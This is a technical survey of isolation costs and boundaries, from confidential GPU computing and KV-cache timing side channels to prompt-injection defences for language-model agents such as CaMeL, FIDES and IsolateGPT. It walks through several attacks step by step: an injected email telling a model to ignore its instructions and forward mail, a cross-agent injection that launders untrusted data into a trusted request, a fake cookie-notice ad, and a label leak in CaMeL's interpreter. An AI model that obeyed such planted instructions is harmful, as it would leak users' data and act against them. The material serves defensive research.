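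When a model runs on several GPUs, the encrypted links between them add overhead that software can't remove. They add the most delay while the model reads the prompt, so longer answers spread that delay over more tokens. For the 229-billion-parameter model, the performance loss fell from 14% with 256-token answers to 1% with 2,048-token answers. Training, which moves far more data between GPUs, lost 10–13% of its performance with 16-bit numbers.

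Yin and Wang measured larger losses on a B300, from 13% for a 27-billion-parameter model to 28% for one that routes each token to a few specialized parts. In one test of the 27-billion-parameter model, turning off the overlap between steps raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode. Most of their B300 results come from single runs.

On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that confidential computing reduced speed by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential speed. The delay before the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively.

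Nearly all these researchers work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, and NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal speed comes from its better results. But the groups broadly agree that the GPU's calculations barely slow down and that software causes most of the large slowdowns. A speed loss of 1–8% seems realistic for a large model on a tuned Blackwell system. An operator who installs standard software and turns on confidential mode could lose a third of normal speed.

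### Forged attestation and direct links

Attestation depends on its signing keys staying secret. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its circuit board and records the traffic. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the repeated patterns let them recover a key that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then forge reports for unprotected virtual machines. They also presented a report from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as if it came from their own, so a customer would have believed that an unprotected workload was confidential.

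Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that it can't fix current processors with an update. The risk is lower in a large cloud company's guarded data centre than in networks that let anyone contribute a machine, such as some blockchain services. Some of those networks are now adding location checks. Customers still have to trust whoever guards the building, though many chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator.

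A newer kind of link could remove much of the remaining overhead. The TDISP standard lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device into its protected area, and the device can then read and write the machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection. Intel's version, TDX Connect, needs a recent Xeon 6 processor, a compatible device, and updates to the operating system and Intel's TDX software (Intel, 2026). Microsoft's support for it in Azure was still in early development, and the drivers that Asad and Grunseid used didn't support it in June 2026.

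### Sharing the KV cache between users

Most people who use the same language model share a server program as well as a GPU. Because that program handles all their requests together, neither partitions nor encrypted virtual machines separate these users from each other.

As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same text, the server can compute the results for that text once and use them for both. This technique, called prefix sharing, saves a lot of computation because many applications put the same long instructions in front of every user's question.

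Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, uses 128 KiB of cache per token with 16-bit numbers, so 2,000 tokens of instructions take up about 260 MB. By a rough calculation, an H100 that performs 400 trillion operations a second would process the instructions in about 70 ms.

| 100 users with the same 2,000-token instructions | Memory for the instructions | GPU time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| One shared copy | 0.26 GB | 0.07 s |
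| A separate copy for each user | 26 GB | 7 s |

Without sharing, the copies would fill a third of an 80 GB GPU, and each user's first answer would start about 70 ms later. Each user's later questions could still reuse that user's copy.

Sharing leaks information because a prompt whose opening is already in the cache gets a faster answer. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), Song and colleagues were the first to exploit this, in 2024, when they reconstructed tokens from vLLM's response times. *Mirage* (2026) describes a later attack, PromptPeek, that tests possible continuations of a prompt. Suppose a clinic's application sends every question in a fixed form that includes the patient's name and illness:

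1. The attacker fills in the form with a guess, such as a known patient's name and "diabetes", and sends it.
2. The attacker measures the time until the first token arrives.
3. A fast answer suggests that someone has already sent the same text. After a slow one, the attacker tries another illness.
4. Once a guess succeeds, the attacker keeps it and starts guessing the next part.

Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker can't just repeat it to get a clearer measurement. The time difference can also be tiny. If the server stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, one more matching block saves Mistral-7B only about 0.6 ms by the same calculation. Other users' requests can easily hide that difference, and *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how competition for the GPU makes the signal unreliable. Busy servers are probably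 harder to attack, but load varies, so it is an unreliable defense.

The simplest defence gives each user a separate part of the cache, which stops this leak between users but loses the savings in the table. *Mirage* also describes SafeKV, which tries to detect private text and shares only the rest. This recovers some of the savings, but any private text that the detector misses can still leak. It may be safer to share only the application's fixed instructions, which contain nothing about any user. In the clinic example, that would keep nearly all the savings and still hide the names and illnesses.

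Separate copies also fill GPU memory sooner. Servers then often move part of the cache to main memory and fetch it back later, which is especially slow in confidential mode. When Yin and Wang timed this for a 3-billion-parameter model on a B300, the first token arrived after 405 ms normally and 935 ms in confidential mode. Turning off the overlap between steps reduced the confidential-mode delay to 413 ms.

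### Capability checks for accelerators

An IOMMU works on whole pages, so an accelerator that needs one small buffer can also reach any other data on the same page. CHERI capabilities could set exact limits, but the processor checks them only for its own instructions, so an accelerator that accesses memory directly bypasses them.

Cheng (2026), in *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*, proposes a hardware unit called CapChecker to close this gap. It sits between the accelerators and memory:

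1. Before a task starts, the driver stores a capability for each of the task's buffers in CapChecker's table. It refuses any capability without a valid tag.
2. Each memory request from the accelerator comes with the numbers of the task and the buffer.
3. CapChecker looks up the matching capability and compares the request with its bounds and permissions.
4. A permitted request goes through. CapChecker blocks any other and reports an error.

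Cheng measured an overhead of under 5%, which makes the design promising for small accelerators with a few fixed buffers, such as video decoders. It isn't ready for GPUs that serve language models. It assumes accelerators don't allocate memory while they run, whereas a KV cache grows with every token. The table also has a limited number of rows, and the driver reports an error when none is free. Cheng lists support for changing memory allocations as future work.

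## Boundaries between language-model agents and their tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a database. Page tables and encrypted virtual machines can block outside access to the agent's memory, but they can't protect it from malicious instructions in a document it has to read. Researchers have therefore started to divide the agent itself into parts with different rights. Crossing these boundaries takes almost no processor time, but the strictest ones stop agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, although they reduce the completion rate less for stronger models.

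### How prompt injection passes a memory boundary

In the simplest kind of agent, one model does all the planning and reading in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to fetch the newest emails.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation again and chooses the next call, until it judges the task finished.

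Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, sent by an attacker, tells the model to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Hiding instructions in data that a model reads is called prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them.

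Putting the mail reader, the model and the mail sender in separate processes wouldn't stop the attack. The hostile email reaches the model through the channel for emails, and the model's command reaches the mail sender through the channel for commands. No component touches memory that it shouldn't, so the MMU has nothing to block. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, noting that an injected prompt can make an agent that is allowed to send email leak secrets in a plausible message.

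Firefox's developers can check each value that comes back from a compromised library, but nobody has a comparable rule for telling a harmful sentence from a harmless one.

Models have become much better at ignoring such sentences. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models that had no protection beyond their training. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and never against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, though. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* cites a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks got past every frontier model they tried.

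### Where the cost lies

On a 3 GHz processor, a boundary crossing of 1,000 cycles takes a third of a microsecond, about a three-millionth of a one-second model call. Even the slowest call that Narayan and colleagues timed, 7.4 µs to a sleeping process, would take less than a hundred-thousandth of that second. Saving registers keeps calls between compartments slow even when the hardware switch takes no time, but it is also too quick to matter in calls between models.

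What costs money and time is that several components may have to read the same text. This overhead is easy to calculate:

token overhead = tokens read by all the components ÷ tokens read by a single agent

Suppose a single agent reads 6,000 tokens of instructions and 44,000 tokens of documents. If it is divided into a planner and a reader, the planner gets the instructions plus 7,000 tokens about the reader's replies and their format, and the reader gets the documents plus 1,000 tokens of questions from the planner.

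| Assumed design | Tokens read | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50,000 | 1 |
| Planner (13,000) and reader (45,000) | 58,000 | 1.16 times |
| Four components that each read everything | 200,000 | 4 times |

Dividing an agent adds little computation if each part reads only what it needs, but a lot if every part reads a full copy of the context. Reusing the KV cache can reduce the computation for some of the repeated text.

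The boundary also keeps information from the planner, which can't adjust its plan to an email it isn't allowed to read. And someone has to write the interfaces, label the data and decide which actions to allow. Tests of actual designs suggest that the missing information and the added work matter more than the extra tokens.

### IsolateGPT: one context for each app

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, divides defences that restrict an agent's actions into isolation, policy control and information-flow control. IsolateGPT is close to pure isolation. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, compare chatbots that run other companies' apps to early web browsers, because all the apps share one context and can influence each other. Their design gives each app its own:

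1. A central component, the hub, receives the user's request, and a planning model in the hub chooses the app.
2. The hub starts a separate process, called a spoke, with that app, its own memory and its own instance of the model.
3. If the app needs help from another app, its spoke asks the hub, which supplies a fixed format for the request and the reply. Ordinary code relays the messages, so there is no model at this point for an attacker to fool.
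4. The user approves the exchange. The hub adds a warning if its own plan for the request didn't include that exchange.

Wu and colleagues tested isolation with two taxi apps, one of which contained instructions for the model to add $10 to its rival's fares. The attack worked when both apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT, where the malicious app's instructions never entered the context that handled the rival's fare.

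Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With it, 7.6% led to a permission request, which the hub always accompanied with a warning. Even a user who approved every request would therefore have let through fewer attacks than succeeded without isolation. But the study didn't test how real users respond, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. The design also doesn't address attacks within a single app, so an attacker can still misuse an email app through a malicious email that it opens.

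IsolateGPT answered the test queries as accurately as the version without isolation. It took longer, especially when a query needed several apps:

| Type of query | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |

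Nearly all the extra time went into planning and retrieving stored information. The apps ran for only a few milliseconds. Each spoke's model had to read a list of everything the other apps could do, which is the kind of division that uses more tokens in the token example. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch, so a system in regular use should be faster. But their test granted all permissions automatically, so the table leaves out the time a person would spend on them.

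### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. One model plans but never reads untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, describes how the parts work together:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools the agent will call and under what conditions.
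2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
3. When the program needs something out of a document, such as a date in an email, the interpreter passes the document to the second model and stores its answer in another variable.
4. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

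In the email example, the attacker's message can corrupt the summary but can't add a command to forward other mail, because the planner finished the program before the message was opened. The policy is meant to stop a subtler attack, in which the program makes the right call but with a recipient or attachment chosen by the attacker.

Writing the plan first is also CaMeL's main weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures arose because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. In some tasks, the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can only follow paths that the planner anticipated. In other cases, a component couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used as if they were the dates requested.

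On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. That was after the exact output format had been added to every tool's description, because the planner has to write code for results it hasn't read.

Those tests used no policies, so they understate the loss from the full design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policies halves its success on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The starkest result for the whole benchmark comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own system, which keeps the usual step-by-step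 loop, finished 59. The 30% figure may be too low because it comes from a competitor and an adapted version of CaMeL, but the other tests also found a loss.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner work step by step and hides only the data that could corrupt it. Each piece of data has two labels. The first records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The second lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a summary of both.

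Two rules use these labels. The agent may take an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people on that information's list of readers.

Labels alone would make an agent nearly useless, because one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only their names. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

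1. The planner fetches the emails. Their contents go into a variable.
2. It has an isolated model with no tools read the variable and answer only yes or no to whether there is a meeting request.
3. The planner reads the answer. An attacker could have influenced it, but a single bit has no room for an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the planner act on it.
4. The isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
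5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable, and FIDES fills in the contents.

The attacker can still cause a false calendar entry, which is much less serious than forwarding the user's mail.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with them on. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company deploying such a system has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from. The researchers also left the yes-or-no restriction out of the tested version because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

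The next table shows how many tasks each version completed when there was no attack. The last column covers tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds in the data.

| Type of task | No defence | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
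| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

On average, success fell from 84% to 50%. Hiding data in variables raised success by about 8 points over labels and policies alone, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, doubled that gain. With policies off, FIDES on o1 came within 6.3 points of an ordinary agent on the same model, so most of the difficulty of working with hidden variables seems to disappear as models improve.

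A better model can't remove the rest of the loss. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The policy can't distinguish this from a prompt injection, so it can allow the action only if the user decides to trust that particular file.

### Measured token overhead

Researchers have measured how many more tokens these designs and some newer ones use than an ordinary agent, or how much more they cost. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, which plans in isolation to resist malicious tool descriptions.

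| Design | Compared with no defence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Guard | 1.45 times the tokens | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| IsolateGPT | 1.85 times the price | Wu and colleagues |
| CaMeL for computer use | 1.88 times the tokens added | Foerster and colleagues |
| CaMeL, median task | 2.82 times the input and 2.73 times the output | *Indirect Prompt Injections* |
| FIDES for computer use | 29.6 times the tokens added | Foerster and colleagues |

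FIDES uses many more tokens than CaMeL on long tasks because its planner rereads the full history at every step, while CaMeL's planner runs once. If each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens to the history, the FIDES planner reads about *a* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a step, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 820,000 over forty. Costa and colleagues hadn't optimized FIDES for efficiency, and they suggest combining several questions into one call. Reusing the KV cache would also help, since most of the history is unchanged between steps.

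An overhead of a factor of two or three is large by the standards of hardware isolation, but token prices have fallen quickly enough to make it tolerable. Wu and colleagues noted that a newer model cost about a twelfth as much as the one they had tested. Failed tasks are a more serious obstacle because cheaper tokens don't prevent them.

### Attacks on the new boundaries

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and it breaks when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. They asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider:

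1. The database agent fetches the records. Its planner never reads them, so the attack has no effect.
2. The coordinator has its isolated reader summarize the records. Its planner doesn't read them either.
3. The coordinator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treats that whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the outsider.

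Untrusted data had become a trusted request just by passing from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool, if the agents can include tool results in their requests.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately. The interpreter refuses any request whose text depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner gets only the names of the data items. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

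Agents that operate a computer have a different weakness. The planner can't predict what will be on the screen, so Foerster and colleagues have it write a long program with a branch for each likely situation. These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a branch but can cause the reader to choose the wrong one. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

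Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but both defences failed against some attacks. Policies don't help much here either, because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

The interpreter can have flaws as well. Garby and colleagues show how a program could get a secret past CaMeL's records, using a bank balance as the example:

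1. The program sets two variables, *first* and *second*, to true. Both are public.
2. If the balance is above some threshold, it sets *first* to false. CaMeL now marks *first* as secret.
3. If *first* is true, it sets *second* to false.
4. If *second* is true, it sends an email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the change in step 3, so CaMeL never marks *second* as secret. The email is then sent, which reveals that the balance is high. Another leak is in the code around the interpreter, which retries after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one bit, whether the policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Both leaks require an unusually structured program, so they are harder to exploit than an ordinary prompt injection. But multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, so it could miss hidden dependencies like the one in the first leak when it checks requests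 between agents.

### How far the hardware analogy goes

A label on data resembles a memory tag, since both are small marks that software attaches and a trusted mechanism checks. CaMeL's interpreter resembles a kernel because it is the only part that can call tools, it is much smaller than the models it controls, and no text can make it break a rule.

The word "capability" has different meanings in CHERI and CaMeL. A CHERI capability gives its holder the right to use some memory. A CaMeL capability records a value's origin and permitted readers, which makes it closer to a label. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in CHERI's sense and cites CHERI as a precedent. In its system, TACIT, the agent acts by writing Scala programs, which can open a file or use the network only through an object that grants that right. The compiler rejects programs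 that try to forge such an object. TACIT also wraps secret data so that only functions without capabilities can process it, and those functions have no way to send it anywhere.

TACIT is therefore closer to Singularity than to a hardware boundary, and it depends on the compiler in the same way. But it doesn't require the model that writes the programs to be trusted, whereas CaMeL requires a trusted planner and protects it by controlling what the planner reads. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss of task performance with TACIT.

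The analogy fails inside the model. A processor checks every memory access against the limits of a page or pointer, but a model's context has no units that can be protected separately. Any token can influence any part of the answer, and the markers that separate the user's words from a tool's output work only as well as the model has learned to follow them. No one can reliably trace which parts of the context influenced an answer, so FIDES treats them all as contributing, and one untrusted sentence makes the entire answer untrusted.

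Several proposals would create smaller units. Some researchers train models to give less weight to instructions from less trusted sources. Instructional Segment Embedding goes further by adding a signal to each token's internal representation that identifies the token as part of the system's instructions, the user's request or outside data. This signal is the closest equivalent to a memory tag inside a model. But the model still has to learn how to use it, and no mechanism blocks a token with the wrong signal. Costa and colleagues class such methods as heuristics that can't give firm guarantees.

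Garby and colleagues instead make the conversation the protected unit. In their small programming language, LLMbda, every conversation has a label, and a program can copy a conversation temporarily. To handle a suspicious email, an agent copies its conversation, reads the email in the copy, keeps the labelled answer and discards the rest, so the original conversation stays trusted. Machine-checked proofs show that untrusted data can't affect trusted results unless the program explicitly permits it, apart from a possible leak through whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proofs don't rule out successful attacks, because they cover how labels spread, and a policy can still permit a harmful action.

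A conversation can serve as the unit of isolation for agents, much as the process did for programs. But isolating whole conversations from each other gives an agent little help when it has to weigh a trusted contract against an untrusted reply, sentence by sentence, within the same conversation.

### Would divided agents survive competition?

Even a boundary that works may disappear if agents without it outperform agents that have it. Two writers took opposing views on this before language-model agents existed.

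Eric Drexler argued in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI can take the form of many services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. Customers mostly want particular results, such as a translation or a circuit design. AI research also breaks down into such tasks, so even very fast progress wouldn't require a single agent with broad, long-term goals. The whole system would be general because it could develop new services when people needed them. Developers could limit what each service knows and use independent services to check each other's work.

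Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favours systems that act for themselves. An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on that advice, so a rival that lets its AI act will be faster. More fundamentally, Branwen argued that acting also makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and where to spend more computation, and it learns more from the results than a system that only answers questions. The essay is about AIs that advise people, not agents divided into components, but a planner that isn't allowed to read its documents has the same handicap, because it can't use what it has just found to decide where to look next.

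Current systems provide some support for both. Dividing the work doesn't seem to cause harm by itself. When Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialized agents under a coordinator, average success across five models was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a single agent. Foerster and colleagues could also swap components. With the same planning method, three quite different computer-operating models solved between 65% and 68% of a set of tasks within five attempts. This is roughly what Drexler's picture would predict.

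The losses appear when a boundary keeps information from the planner, as Branwen's argument suggests. CaMeL's most common failure is a plan that can't respond to what the agent finds. The same problem affects computer use, and the headline figures understate it. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the design solved 28% of the tasks that the unprotected model could do. Their reported gain for a small open model also compares the protected model's score over several attempts with the unprotected model's usual score. With one attempt, the protected model would score about 22%, slightly below the unprotected model's 24%.

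Better models may reduce this handicap, since they anticipate more situations and cope better with hidden data. But they also fall for fewer attacks without any boundary, so a company that looks only at benchmark results has less reason to accept the remaining loss. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. The boundary's advantage would show up mainly against attackers who adapt to the model, and there is little sign of such attackers in ordinary use.

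Not all tasks require this choice. In the FIDES tests, the steps depended on untrusted data in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, so a planner that can't read the data should be able to complete most of the others. Drexler's kind of division could plausibly last for those tasks. The share was over 40% in banking and Slack, where an agent that reads everything has a lasting advantage unless users are willing to say which sources it may trust.
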